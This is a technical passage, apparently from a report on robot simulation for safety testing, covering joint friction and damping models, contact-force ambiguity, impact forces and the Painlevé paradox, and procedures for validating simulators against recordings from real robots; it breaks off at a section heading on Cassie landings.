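friction limit = K_v |ω| + K_c + K_l × load + e^(−|ω/v_s|^α) × (K_s + K_ls × load)

The first term is joint damping, which grows with speed, and the second is dry joint friction, which acts even at very low speed. The third grows with the load on the gears, because teeth pressed together harder are harder to slide. The last term adds friction at rest and fades once the joint moves faster than about v_s, and α sets the shape of the curve.

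To show that joint friction depends on load, researchers mounted servos on a pendulum, fixed the motor command, and moved the pendulum by hand to the highest and lowest positions at which it would stay put. The range of torques that friction could hold widened as the load rose, which a model with constant dry friction cannot reproduce. In a harmonic drive, a compact gearbox common in robot arms, friction can grow with the square of the load. Some screw drives lock, so no outside load can turn them backwards.

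Two more effects, backlash and delay, are separate from friction. Backlash is the small angle through which a joint turns freely before the gear teeth meet. Delay is the time between a command and the motor's response. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) estimated the delay at 7.5 milliseconds on two four-legged robots, ANYmal and Tytan.

According to Duclusaud and colleagues, MuJoCo and NVIDIA's earlier simulator Isaac Gym model joint friction with only the first two terms of the formula, damping and constant dry friction. MuJoCo's documentation now also describes a DC motor model that covers the electrical lag of the windings, a limit on how fast torque can rise, and dry friction in the motor. These options help only if someone measures their parameters.

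### ODE's frictionless hinges

A pendulum on an ODE hinge can swing forever because, as ODE's *FAQ* explains, the engine "models a universe with frictionless hinges". ODE's *HOWTO Damping* adds that simulated objects sometimes gain energy with no physical source. Since version 0.9, users have been able to remove energy with a built-in damping function. After each time step, the function compares the linear and angular speed of every body with a threshold, 0.01 by default, and multiplies any speed above it by (1 − scale). The default scale is zero, which means no damping.

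Suppose an engineer sets the scale to 0.01 and uses a one-millisecond step. After one second, a freely moving body has

(1 − 0.01)^1000 = 0.004%

of its speed left. With a two-millisecond step the function acts only 500 times, and 0.66% of the speed is left, about 150 times as much. The scale is therefore not a physical constant and, like ERP and CFM, means little in a test record without the time step. To keep the same damping at two milliseconds, the engineer would have to raise the scale to 0.0199.

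The function also ignores mass, so a heavy thigh and a light foot lose the same fraction of their speed. ODE's own guide therefore calls it unsuitable for friction or air drag. And it slows each body relative to the world, whereas a joint's damper resists only the motion of one link relative to the next. This matters when a robot falls. Under gravity g, a body with linear damping cannot fall much faster than

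g × Δt / scale = 9.81 × 0.001 / 0.01 ≈ 1 metre per second

A real body passes that speed after falling five centimetres. In the simulator, the toppling robot falls much more slowly, which gives the policy far more time to stop the fall. This setting makes a "does not fall" test too easy, so anyone judging an old ODE test should first check for a non-zero linear scale.

Body damping cannot replace dry friction either, because it switches off below a threshold speed, where dry friction matters most. An engineer can add dry friction with ODE's joint motor, which drives a joint towards a target speed with a limited torque. If the target speed is zero and the torque limit equals the joint's dry friction, the motor holds the joint still until a larger torque moves it.

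### Damping as a soft constraint

In 2010, Drumwright and colleagues listed shortcomings, including poor support for practical joint damping. Around the same time, Drumwright and Shell applied the maximum dissipation principle to joints as well as contacts in *Modeling Contact Friction and Joint Friction in Dynamic Robotic Simulation*.

The obvious way to add damping is to read the joint's speed at the start of the step and apply a torque of −k_d × ω, where k_d is the damping coefficient. For a joint with inertia I this gives

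new speed = old speed × (1 − k_d Δt / I)

If k_d Δt / I is greater than 2, the joint's velocity reverses and grows at every step, and the simulation diverges. Light parts reach this limit at low damping. The finger links of the Sandia hand used with the simulated Atlas humanoid have inertias of around 10⁻⁶ kg m². If that is the inertia I about the joint, a time step Δt of one millisecond allows a damping coefficient k_d of at most 0.002 N m s/rad.

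For the Virtual Robotics Challenge, Hsu and Peters instead imposed damping as a soft constraint on the joint, using the two numbers that ODE already has for constraint errors and softness. For a spring of stiffness k_p and a damper k_d, the settings are

ERP = k_p Δt / (k_p Δt + k_d)

CFM = 1 / (k_p Δt + k_d)

A joint with a stiffness of 40 N m/rad and a damping of 1 N m s/rad needs an ERP of 0.038 and a CFM of 0.96 at one millisecond, and an ERP of 0.074 and a CFM of 0.93 at two. A pure damper has no stiffness, so k_p is zero and the formulas reduce to

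ERP = 0,  CFM = 1 / k_d

The time step has dropped out. The constraint now makes the resisting torque equal to k_d times the speed at the end of the step, and the solver finds torque and speed together. The update becomes

new speed = old speed / (1 + k_d Δt / I)

which stays stable for any positive k_d. With an inertia of 0.1 kg m² and a damping of 1, the exact equation leaves 0.0045% of the speed after one second. The constraint leaves 0.0048% at one millisecond and 0.0050% at two. So k_d is a physical constant in a way that ODE's scale is not, and an engineer can compare it with a measurement on the robot. Whether anyone has made that measurement is a separate question.

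### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

In the June 2013 challenge, the simulated Atlas had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a fire hose. The real Atlas has 28 hydraulic joints. Its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, supplied the masses, shapes and joint limits on angle, speed and torque, but Hsu and Peters had no details of the hydraulics. They modelled each joint as a simple pin with a torque command and applied each limit separately, so a simulated joint could deliver its full torque up to its top speed.

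The simulation left out static joint friction. It included joint damping, partly to keep the solver stable, with coefficients chosen by a "back of the envelope estimate" of realistic values. A value that keeps the solver stable can be higher than the robot's true damping, and the published account does not compare the two.

For the ankle, Hsu and Peters relied on shifting inertia between the connected parts, about the directions in which the joint cannot turn:

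new inertia of part 1 = I₁ + α (I₂ − I₁)

and the same for part 2 with the numbers swapped, so that the total stays the same. A small α goes a long way. At α = 0.01 the ratio falls from 9,017 to about 98.

Grasping is the clearest example of how a numerical fix can decide the result of a test. The contest required the hand to hold an object indefinitely. In one demonstration the object weighed 5.39 kg and each finger link about 10 grams. The fingers chattered, the solver did not transmit enough force through them, and the object slowly slipped out. Hsu and Peters raised the damping in the finger joints until the grasp held. They point out that with infinite damping a finger joint becomes a fixed joint. If "does not drop the load" had been a safety property, the simulated hand would have passed partly because the damping had been tuned until it did. A real geared finger might also hold the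 object, since dry friction in its gears resists the load pushing the finger open, but the simulation would not be evidence of that.

Other parts of the contest used similar substitutions. When the hose coupling lined up well enough with the pipe, the program created a screw joint between them instead of simulating the threads. The vehicle's seat was rigid, so the organisers covered it with a damping field to help the robot sit, but sitting remained difficult.

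These choices were reasonable for the contest. Every team faced the same physics, and the simulation had to run close to real time. Solving the contacts more accurately, with over 250 iterations per step, would have slowed it to about 0.4 times real time. The organisers wanted a stable simulation for comparing software and made no claim about failure rates on hardware. However, a safety assessor who reuses such a model also takes on its damping values.

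### A joint that passes in simulation and hits its stop

A single joint is enough to show what a wrong damping value can do. The joint has an inertia I of 0.1 kg m². Its controller pulls it towards a target angle with a position gain P of 40 N m/rad, and brakes it with a velocity gain D of 1 N m s/rad. Bjelonic and colleagues use the same standard model for a robot's joint:

I × acceleration + (d + D) × speed + P × angle = P × target

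Here d is the damping of the joint itself. The equation contains only the sum d + D, so damping in the gears has the same effect as braking by the controller. When the controller commands a sudden move, the joint overshoots by a fraction that depends on the damping ratio ζ:

ζ = (d + D) / (2 √(I P))

overshoot = e^(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

With a simulated joint damping of 1, the damping ratio ζ is 0.5 and the joint overshoots by 16%. If the real joint has almost no damping, ζ is 0.25 and it overshoots by 44%.

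The safety property is that the joint must not hit its mechanical stop. The controller commands a move of 0.5 radians from rest, and the stop is at 0.6 radians, 20% beyond the target. In the simulator, the joint peaks at 0.58 radians in every run, so the controller passes. On the robot, the joint would peak at 0.72 radians without the stop, so it hits the stop at almost 5 radians per second.

By the same formula, the overshoot stays below 20% only if the joint's own damping is at least 0.82 N m s/rad. The pass in simulation supports a claim about the hardware if a measurement shows the real damping is above that figure. Typical values are little help because they vary widely between robots. Bjelonic and colleagues estimated about 0.17 at a hip joint of Tytan, which has low-ratio gears, and about 5 on ANYmal, which has harmonic drives. With Tytan's value, the joint in the example would overshoot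 by 38%.

Other omissions make the example worse. If the simulator leaves out a reflected motor inertia of 0.1 kg m², the real joint has twice the simulated inertia and, without joint damping, overshoots by 57%. A delay inside the feedback loop acts like negative damping and, to a first approximation, reduces the velocity gain by P times the delay. A delay of 7.5 milliseconds therefore lowers the gain from 1 to 0.7. The delay does less harm when the joint's own electronics close the loop and only the policy's targets arrive late.

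### When the error runs the other way

If the simulator has too little damping, the overshoot test becomes too strict. The simulated joint hits its stop when the real one does not, which wastes the engineer's time but puts nobody at risk. Too little damping can be dangerous, however, if the robot has to move quickly, because the simulated joint responds faster than the real one. If the same joint has a real damping of 5 and a simulated damping of zero, it covers 90% of a commanded move in 0.09 seconds in the simulator but takes 0.32 seconds in reality. A leg that catches a stumble in simulation may therefore arrive too late on the ramp.

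Bjelonic and colleagues saw a similar failure on ANYmal. They trained one policy in a simulator that had the robot's geometry and masses but no model of its actuators. The simulator therefore omitted joint damping of about 5, which was most of the damping in the real joint because the controller's velocity gain was only 0.6. On hardware, the policy lost control within about three seconds of walking forward at a commanded 1 metre per second, and a crane caught the robot. The policy could still turn on the spot. The simulator also lacked the fitted inertia, friction and delay, so the experiment does not show how much of the failure came from the missing damping.

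Dry friction helps a robot keep its posture when the power fails, but it also makes a position-controlled joint stop short of its target by up to the friction torque divided by the position gain. With 2 N m of friction and a gain of 40 N m/rad, that is 0.05 radians, or 2 centimetres at the end of a 40-centimetre leg. The table shows which tests each error makes too easy or too hard.

| Error in the simulator | Tests that become too easy | Tests that become too hard |
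|---|---|---|
| Joint damping too high | Staying clear of joint stops, holding a grasp | Catching a stumble with a fast step |
| Dry friction missing | Stopping exactly on target, yielding when a person pushes the arm | Keeping posture without power |
| Full torque at every speed | Recovering from a hard push | Staying below a speed limit |
| Reflected motor inertia missing | Limiting the force of a collision | Staying in place after a knock |
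| Delay missing | Most tests that rely on fast feedback | Few, if any |

Therefore, no single damping value is conservative for every safety property. Raising the damping makes the test for slow legs stricter but the joint-stop test easier to pass, so an engineer has to run the two tests with different values.

### Fitting the joint to the robot

Engineers can fit the joint model to recordings from the robot instead of guessing. In 2019 researchers trained a neural network, called an actuator network, to predict a joint's torque from its recent motion. They trained it on about four minutes of data from torque sensors, which many robots lack. Several newer methods need only joint encoders, which measure joint angles.

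Bjelonic and colleagues' method, PACE, fits the simulated joints to recordings of the real robot. They hang the robot in the air and record its joints as they all swing at gradually rising frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds. They then replay the same commands in 4,096 parallel simulations, each with different joint settings, and use an evolutionary search to find the settings whose motion best matches the recording. The search fits the armature, damping, dry friction and a constant angle offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. For a robot with 12 joints, that is 49 parameters. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

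In tests on a single motor, the fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare rotor and within 15% with the heaviest weights attached. Agreement was looser on the whole robot, where the fitted inertia of one of Tytan's hip joints was about four times the value expected from its motor. The researchers attributed this partly to errors in the leg's design data. A fitted value can compensate for an error elsewhere in the model, so the fitted values are best treated as settings that make the simulator move like the robot.

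The fitted simulator followed ANYmal's leg motion in the air more closely than the manufacturer's current actuator network, which showed a bias of about 5 degrees. On the ground the two did equally well. Policies trained with either model walked at about 0.85 metres per second under the command at which the policy with no actuator model had failed. With PACE, ANYmal covered 4.1 kilometres and Tytan 6.1 kilometres on a running track, each on one battery charge. The researchers had not varied the joint settings during training, which engineers often do to make a policy tolerant of errors, so the result is good evidence that a fitted joint model can carry over to level ground.

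*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the PACE method to a UR7e, an industrial robot arm with considerable joint friction. With friction, armature and delay set to zero, the simulated joint angles differed from the real ones by about 7 degrees (root mean square). After fitting, the difference was under 2 degrees. An error of 2 degrees at one joint still moves a gripper half a metre away by 1.7 centimetres, but the paper reports that the simulation was accurate enough for a policy to insert pegs on the real arm. The joint errors were measured on recordings made with fixed commands, whereas a policy can correct its errors as it goes.

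Kovalev and colleagues fitted their models with a differentiable version of MuJoCo, which can calculate how the motion error changes with each setting. They attached a bar to a motor with a 210:1 gearbox, recorded 40-second training runs, and tested the fits on a separate 10-second run. A model built from torque measurements on a test stand had an average position error of 14.2 milliradians. Fitting three parameters to the recorded motion reduced this to 8.7, and fitting a small neural network reduced it to 7.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair because shafts on the test stand kept breaking under high load, so the researchers stopped collecting data in that range. They acknowledge that this gap probably biased the result. A search without derivatives also reached 8.7 with three parameters, so the differentiable simulator was needed only for the neural network.

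The same researchers then fitted armature, damping and dry friction for a legged robot called miniPi and trained two walking policies, identical except for the joint model. Over ten seven-second runs on the real robot, the policy trained with default joint settings travelled 1.12 metres on average and veered 109 degrees off course. The one trained with fitted settings travelled 1.64 metres and veered 27 degrees. This is a large gain from fitting three numbers per joint type, but the baseline was weak, because the default settings were just the values the simulator uses when none are specified. A careful engineer would have done better by hand. Even with fitted settings, the robot's motion still differed noticeably from its simulated motion, since it veered 27 degrees in seven seconds.

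These studies give strong reason to fit the joints before running any safety test, since half a minute of recorded motion can remove much of the error. But a fit is valid only for conditions like those of the recording. PACE records legs swinging in the air, where the gears carry little load. If friction grows with load, as Duclusaud and colleagues found, a fit made in the air may understate it when the robot stands on the ramp with a heavy payload. Bjelonic and colleagues also warn that temperature and wear shift the fitted values, and that the motor's firmware must run in the same mode during the recording and in use. Kovalev and colleagues repeated one of their fits 25 times from different starting points and got the same values to within 1%. This shows that the search is reliable, but not that the values will hold for a warm motor or another robot of the same model.

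The joint model leaves out some of the real robot's limits. In PACE's fitted simulator, ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second, but the real robot reached only about 3 because its battery could supply at most 32 amperes. None of the fitted models described here has a separate term for backlash. For a safety test on the ramp, the engineer should record the joints cold and warm, and with the heaviest load the operating conditions allow. The test should then be run with the whole range of fitted values instead of their average.

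## When contact forces and outcomes are not unique

Some safety properties limit force instead of motion. For example, a robot arm must not press too hard on a person, and a heavy walking robot must not overload a floor panel. A rigid-body simulator can predict the motion correctly and still compute the wrong individual contact forces, because the motion depends only on their combined effect on each body.

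### A table with four legs

Take a square table that weighs 400 N, with its weight in the middle and a leg at each corner. The safety property is that no leg presses on the floor with more than 120 N. Since the table neither sinks nor tips, the four forces, numbered in order round the table, must satisfy

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ = 400

f₁ + f₂ = f₃ + f₄

f₁ + f₄ = f₂ + f₃

These are three equations for four unknowns. Diagonally opposite legs must carry the same load, but one diagonal pair can carry more than the other. The legs may carry 100 N each, which passes, or 150, 50, 150 and 50 N, which fails. The table stands still in both cases. Beker and colleagues write that, for a box on four corners, only the sum of the forces is determined. This is slightly imprecise, because the tipping equations also constrain the forces, leaving only one number free.

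On a real table, the missing equation comes from how far each leg and the floor under it compress. Suppose each leg acts as a spring with stiffness 200,000 N/m under a rigid top. If the legs are equally long, each carries 100 N. If one is a millimetre short, that leg and the one opposite carry 50 N each, and the other two carry 150 N each. The 120 N limit holds only if the length error is under 0.4 millimetres, and a rigid simulation contains no information about differences that small.

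Unlike such a table, a four-legged robot can have unique foot forces. If each leg has three joints, each foot touches the ground at one point and the controller sets every joint torque, those torques determine the foot forces unless a leg is fully straight. The forces are ambiguous again if the program holds the joints still with constraints, as ODE's joint motors do, or if dry friction locks them, because the joint torques are then unknown too. They are also ambiguous when a foot touches the ground at several points. The total force on the foot may then be unique even though the force at each point is arbitrary, so an engineer should apply a force limit to the whole foot where the hazard allows it.

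### Which forces a solver reports

Many solvers, including ODE's QuickStep, work through the contacts one at a time. Beker and colleagues explain that the resulting forces can depend on the solver's starting values and the order of its updates. Suppose the table's weight is all in a thin, uniform top, the floor is frictionless, and a plain solver of this type starts with every force at zero. If it takes the corners in order round the table, the forces settle at 114 and 86 N, and the table passes the 120 N limit. If it takes the two ends of one diagonal first, they settle at 129 and 71 N, and the table fails.

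ODE's manual warns users about this. It lists complaints from 2008 to 2012 about "weird and inconsistent forces and torques" in the joint readings, and quotes the explanation that the solver need not spread forces evenly as long as they add up correctly on each body. The complaints all predate the 2013 repair of QuickStep's force feedback, so the bug it fixed may have caused some of them, but the explanation applies to later versions too. In principle, a positive CFM singles out one set of forces, but the double-precision default is so small that 20 passes barely move the forces towards that set.

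Le Lidec and colleagues saw the same thing when they simulated a 1 kg cube dragged across a plane and recorded the sideways force at each of its four contacts. The cube stuck for about the first quarter of a second. During that time, the contact-by-contact solvers produced opposing sideways forces that would stretch a real cube, although nothing was pulling it sideways. These internal forces had no effect on the motion. Once the cube slid, they vanished under the exact contact laws but persisted in the RaiSim model. A solver that used ADMM to treat all the contacts together produced none. The researchers stress that this advantage of global solvers has been observed but not yet proved. Beker and colleagues add that ADMM's answer also depends on its starting values, so a solver that starts from the previous step's uneven forces might keep them.

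A simulated force reading can be wrong even if it contains no internal forces, because a real robot that lands with its feet slightly too far apart does push outwards against the floor. The artificial softness in MuJoCo and Drake selects the forces with the smallest weighted sum of squares, which spreads the load over redundant contacts. For a check against a force limit, this is close to the most favourable answer available. For the table with one short leg, an even spread gives 100 N per leg, while two of the real legs carry 150 N each.

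An engineer can avoid depending on the solver's answer by fixing the simulated motion and finding the largest force each contact could carry without breaking the friction rule. This is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it. For the table, that maximum is 200 N per leg. A 250 N limit would therefore hold whichever solver ran the test, but checking a 120 N limit would require load cells under the real legs.

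Arbitrary forces can also change the motion if the policy reads them. Le Lidec and colleagues note that internal forces may not match what force sensors measure. A policy that times its steps by the simulated load on each foot may therefore behave differently on hardware, even if the simulator correctly predicts the robot's motion for given motor commands.

### The force of an impact

Suppose part of a robot arm hits a fixed surface at 0.5 metres per second and stops without bouncing. Its effective mass, the mass that the surface has to stop at that point, is 2 kg. The surface must supply an impulse, or force multiplied by time, of 1 newton-second. With rigid contact the simulator delivers all of it within one time step, so it reports

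force = mass × speed / Δt

The force reading is 1,000 N with a one-millisecond step and 500 N with a two-millisecond step, although the arm stops in both cases. Perfectly rigid bodies would stop instantly under an infinite force, and the reading is finite only because the simulator spreads the stop over a time step. In ODE, a fully bouncy contact doubles the reading, and the default ERP can add up to 20%, depending on how far the part has sunk into the surface when the program detects the contact.

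A real surface gives way and spreads the force over several milliseconds. If it acts as a spring, the arm's kinetic energy goes into compressing it, and the force peaks at

peak force = speed × √(stiffness × mass)

That is about 71 N at a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and 194 N at 75,000 N/m. ODE can simulate such a spring through the contact's ERP and CFM. According to its manual, the result matches a first-order implicit calculation, but such calculations damp the motion artificially. The table shows the effect when the contact begins exactly at the start of a step.

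| Contact | True peak for this model | Reading at 1 ms | Reading at 2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | infinite | 1,000 N | 500 N |
| Spring, 75,000 N/m | 194 N | 167 N | 146 N |
| Spring, 10,000 N/m | 71 N | 67 N | 63 N |

The spring readings are too low, which is dangerous when checking a force limit, but they approach the true peak as the step shrinks. At 0.1 milliseconds, the stiffer spring gives 191 N, while the rigid reading rises to 10,000 N. Halving the step is therefore a quick way to check an old test. If the peak doubles, the reading gives no information about the surface. A rigid reading can also be too low, since a ten-millisecond step would give only 100 N.

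Force limits for contact with people apply to the physical peak force, so contact forces from a rigid simulation should not be compared with them. The engineer can instead estimate the peak from the simulated impact speed and effective mass, together with a measured stiffness. The effective mass must include the reflected inertia of the motor. For a single joint, including a reflected inertia of 0.1 kg m² adds 1.1 kg at a point 30 centimetres from the axis and raises the calculated peak on the stiffer spring from 194 to about 240 N. The formula also leaves out damping in the surface and any further push from the motors, and that push matters if the arm pins someone against a wall.

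### Landing on two feet at once

When impacts happen at the same time, the order in which their forces act is generally unknown, and different orders can lead to different motions (Halm and Posa, 2019, *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts*). Halm and Posa describe simultaneous impacts as common in robotics.

The contact laws allow three outcomes when a rigid torso drops 40 centimetres onto two feet set 20 centimetres apart. The torso's centre of mass is 50 centimetres above the feet, its mass is spread like that of a 60-centimetre upright rod, and the feet neither bounce nor slip. If both feet stop at the same moment, the torso stands still. If the left foot stops an instant earlier, the torso pivots on it, comes down on the right foot and keeps turning at about 0.9 radians per second, fast enough to topple to the right. If the right foot stops first,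 the torso topples to the left.

A simulator treats the two impacts as simultaneous if it detects both in the same time step. The torso lands at 2.8 metres per second, so it falls 2.8 millimetres in a one-millisecond step. A sideways tilt of 0.8 degrees is enough to put the two impacts in different steps. With a smaller tilt, the result depends on when the step begins. If the engineer always drops the torso exactly level, it stands in every test.

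Halm and Posa calculate a set of possible velocities after an impact instead of a single one. They extend Routh's method, which builds up the impulse at a contact gradually and tracks the changing velocity, to several contacts. Their equation is a differential inclusion, which permits a range of rates of change at each moment. They prove that every solution ends, which to their knowledge is the first such guarantee for a model of simultaneous frictional impacts that allows a set of outcomes. The engineer doesn't need to know the order of the impacts if every velocity in the set is safe. If some are unsafe, the set alone is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't include the probability of each outcome.

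### The Painlevé paradox

Friction can cause trouble even at a single contact, as Paul Painlevé pointed out in 1895. A familiar example is chalk that skips when someone pushes it tip-first across a blackboard. A robot is in a similar position when its foot slides forward and its body leans back behind it.

Friction then pushes the foot backwards, which turns the body in the direction that drives the foot into the floor. The floor has to push up harder to keep the foot out, but a harder push also increases the friction. The upward acceleration of the foot is

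a + p × f_n

where a is its acceleration without any contact force and f_n is the normal force. Usually p is positive, so pushing up on the foot accelerates it upwards. For a rigid body of mass m on one sliding foot,

p = (1/m) × [1 + κ cos θ (cos θ − μ sin θ)]

Here θ is the angle between the ground and the line from the foot to the centre of mass, and κ is the square of the ratio of that line's length to the radius of gyration, which measures how widely the mass is spread. For a uniform rod, κ is 3 and p can be negative only if the friction coefficient exceeds 1.33. A compact body on a long, light leg needs much less friction. If the torso from the landing example slid on a single foot 50 centimetres from its centre of mass, κ would be 8.3 and p could turn negative at a coefficient of 0.73, which a good rubber sole can reach on dry ground, when θ is about 72 degrees.

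When p is negative, the rigid contact equations have either no solution or two. If the foot is already accelerating downwards, there is no solution, because no finite force can keep it out of the floor. If the body is rotating fast enough to lift the foot, the foot may either leave the ground with no force on it or keep sliding under a force of a/|p|.

Simulators that advance in time steps can avoid the first difficulty because they work with impulses. The foot can jam, stopping abruptly within one step although nothing has struck it. The second difficulty remains, since Beker and colleagues note that the exact laws can still allow several motions after a step. When the cone relaxation has a solution, it gives a single motion, but only because it changes the contact law. A unique answer from MuJoCo or Drake is therefore not evidence that the exact laws allow only one motion.

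The ambiguity can matter for safety because a robot can pitch forwards if its foot jams but fall backwards if the foot slides. An engineer can check for this ambiguity by computing p for every sliding foot from the mass matrix and contact geometry, which the simulator already has. If p stays positive throughout the test, this form of the paradox did not arise.

### Looking for the other outcomes

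A solver normally returns one outcome without indicating that others were possible. Repeating the run won't reveal them if the program resolves every ambiguous case the same way. Suppose that one ramp crossing in 50 includes an ambiguous landing, that the real robot falls in half of those, and that the simulated robot always stays up. The real failure rate is then at least 1%, yet 10,000 simulated crossings without a fall would seem to show that it is below 0.03%.

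The engineer therefore has to vary the details that decide such cases. For landings, this means varying the robot's tilt and joint angles within the accuracy of the real machine, and shifting the start of the run by a fraction of a time step. For contact forces, it means shuffling the order of the contacts and starting the solver from different forces. Repeating runs with a smaller step and a different contact model, as for sliding feet, may expose further cases. The cautious choice is to count any run whose verdict changes as a failure. These checks can reveal an ambiguity but cannot prove that there is none, because the dangerous outcome may not occur in any of the varied runs.

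### The reply that real bodies do one thing

A real table puts a definite load on each leg, and a real torso either stands or falls. The ambiguity comes from treating bodies as perfectly rigid. A compliant contact model, in which surfaces give way under load, supplies the missing equation. Le Lidec and colleagues point out that physical compliance enters the solver's equations in the same way as numerical softness, so an engineer can use measured values where a program would otherwise use arbitrary ones.

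This answers the objection about forces if someone makes the measurements, but it is a weaker answer for the landing torso. A compliant model gives one outcome for each exact starting position, but a tiny change in tilt or in the stiffness of one foot may still determine whether the torso falls. The test therefore needs a realistic spread of tilts and stiffnesses, which the simulator cannot supply by itself.

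Compliance also adds computation. If the program calculates the spring force from the positions at the start of each step, the simulation becomes unstable once the step exceeds 2√(m/k). For a foot with an effective mass of 0.1 kg on a floor with a stiffness of 2 million N/m, that limit is 0.45 milliseconds. An implicit method can take longer steps but lowers the peaks, as in the impact table. ODE's developers chose hard contacts because they considered virtual springs difficult to get right and "extremely error-prone". Compliance along the surface also brings back the creep that lets a gripped object slip. For tasks that depend on static friction, such as grasping, Beker and colleagues recommend the exact laws, even though those laws can allow several answers.

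None of this matters much for a robot that walks slowly on level ground and only has to stay upright, because the choice between equivalent contact forces doesn't change its motion. When an arm must stay under a force limit, driving the real arm into an instrumented plate a few dozen times may take less work than measuring every stiffness and length that a compliant model needs. The simulator is still useful for choosing which poses and speeds to test.

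## Comparing the simulator with the robot

A simulator's errors vary by robot and task, so an engineer can learn their size only by measuring them. Engineers usually record the real robot, simulate the same runs, and compare the results.

### The validation procedure

1. Record runs on the real robot across the stated operating conditions. Log the joint angles and speeds, the motor torques, the position and tilt of the body, and the quantity in the safety property, such as the force under each foot.

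2. Start the simulated robot in the recorded starting state, apply the measured torques at the recorded times, and compare the two motions.

3. Using only some of the runs, adjust the joint and contact parameters until the motions agree as closely as possible.

4. Fix the parameters and test them on the remaining runs.

5. Report the error on those runs in the quantity the safety property uses, and keep its sign.

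In step 3, fitting everything at once is risky because too much joint damping can make up for a contact that is too bouncy. With both errors, the simulator may match the recordings but fail elsewhere. It is safer to fit the joints first, with the robot off the ground, and then the contacts. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColiseum*, used this order with a robot arm, fixing the arm's settings before fitting the objects it handled.

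The test in step 4 is weak if the two sets of runs have too much in common. The second half of a recording shares its floor, motor temperature and starting state with the first half, and Yin and colleagues don't count fitting to one half and testing on the other as independent validation. *Ostrich* (2026) drove a wheeled robot over a pallet, fitted three physics engines to four of the drives, and tested them on ten others.

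A harder test holds back a whole type of contact. *Factorized Tactile Representation and Control for Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) describes recordings of a touch-sensitive gripper pad during 280 pokes, 45 grasps of a narrow bar and 20 grasps that loaded the whole pad. One test held back some of the contact positions, and a stricter one held back every grasp of the bar. On the ramp, the engineer could fit the simulator to ordinary walking and test it on stumbles. Certification needs the stricter test because a real fall may well involve a type of contact that nobody recorded.

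An experiment by Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, shows why the comparison in step 5 should use the quantity in the safety property. Their four-legged robot has linkages in its legs that the simulator replaces with a plain chain of joints. A learned policy rocked the robot's body five times a second while one rear foot stood on a force plate. Under every leg model they tried, the simulated rocking speed differed from the real one by at most 5% of its full range, so an engineer who compared only the body's motion would have accepted any of them. But the error in the foot force was 27.1 N with the plain model and 9.5 N with a model that distributed the motors' inertia and damping correctly.

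The best model also depended on the task. A third version, which added the inertia of the linkage, had a slightly larger force error of 10.2 N. But when the robot walked in a circle, this version's error in forward speed was 0.07 metres per second, compared with 0.16 or more for the other two.

All these figures are root-mean-square errors, which average over a whole recording, but a force limit depends on the peak. If a simulated peak is 100 N too low for one millisecond and the rest of the simulated force matches the measurement exactly, the root-mean-square error over one second is only about 3 N. A peak of the right height that comes a few milliseconds late produces a large error, even though the simulation correctly predicts whether the force exceeds the limit. The engineer should therefore compare the peaks separately.

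### Replaying torques and running the policy

A torque replay and a closed-loop run can give very different impressions of how accurate a simulator is. A torque replay applies the real robot's exact torques to the simulated robot, without correcting its motion. In a closed-loop run, the policy reads the simulated robot's state and reacts to it.

Yin and colleagues simulate their arm with a stiff position controller, whose gain is 1,000 N m/rad. If the simulator omits 1 N m of friction at a joint, this controller limits the resulting position error to about 0.06 degrees, but the simulated motor supplies the wrong torque to reach that position. In a torque replay, without position feedback, the same omission puts a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m² about 3 degrees off after a tenth of a second. Over 15 long runs, the arm's average position errors ranged from 0.035 to 1.002 degrees, depending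 on the joint and the motion, while the torque error at one joint reached 2.2 N m. The researchers report position and torque errors separately because strong feedback can keep position errors small even when the model is poor.

Feedback can also amplify an error that does not appear in a replay. Torques measured at the motor already include any delay between command and response, so a simulator that omits the delay can still pass a replay perfectly. In closed loop, however, a delay of 25 milliseconds would roughly cancel the controller's braking of the joint that hit its stop in the earlier example, and the real joint could oscillate while the simulated one settled.

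For a balancing robot, a long torque replay is too severe a test. A standing robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and without correction a small error in its tilt grows as

error after time t = starting error × cosh(t √(g/h))

where h is the height of its centre of mass. At a height of 50 centimetres, an error of 0.1 degrees in the measured starting tilt becomes about 4 degrees after one second, even in a perfect simulator. The engineer can avoid this by cutting the recording into short pieces and restarting the simulation from the measured state each time.

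*R2S-Eval* (2026) found a similar problem in grasping. When it replayed recorded joint angles, tiny errors in an object's starting pose changed the timing of contacts and turned real successes into simulated failures. Its program therefore shifts and turns the object slightly at random and retries, up to eight times, until the replay succeeds. This is reasonable for producing matching examples, but in a safety validation it would hide disagreements between the simulator and the robot. The engineer should instead simulate all the plausible starting poses and report how many succeed.

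A complete validation needs both replay, which helps find the faulty part of the model, and closed-loop runs, which show whether the simulator predicts what this policy will do on this robot.

### 550 cube tosses

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three simulators with recorded impacts, beginning with 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. A cube has no motors or joints, so almost any error must come from the contact. They started each simulation from the measured state and, for each simulator, searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that gave the lowest average error. They used 1,480 steps per second, and smaller steps did not improve the predictions.

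| Simulator | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% of the cube's width | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

The position errors amount to between 1.4 and 2.5 centimetres. The researchers fitted and scored the simulators on the same tosses, so the study lacks step 4, but three parameters can hardly overfit 550 tosses. (Anyone repeating the test should check the cube's inertia. The published figure of 0.0081 kg m² is impossible for a cube of that size weighing 0.37 kg, and 0.00081 is probably meant.)

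The Drake and Bullet simulators made the cube bounce too little. This usually made little difference, but sometimes the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its impacts were too soft and lasted too long, and it sank further into the table.

### 22 landings by Cassie

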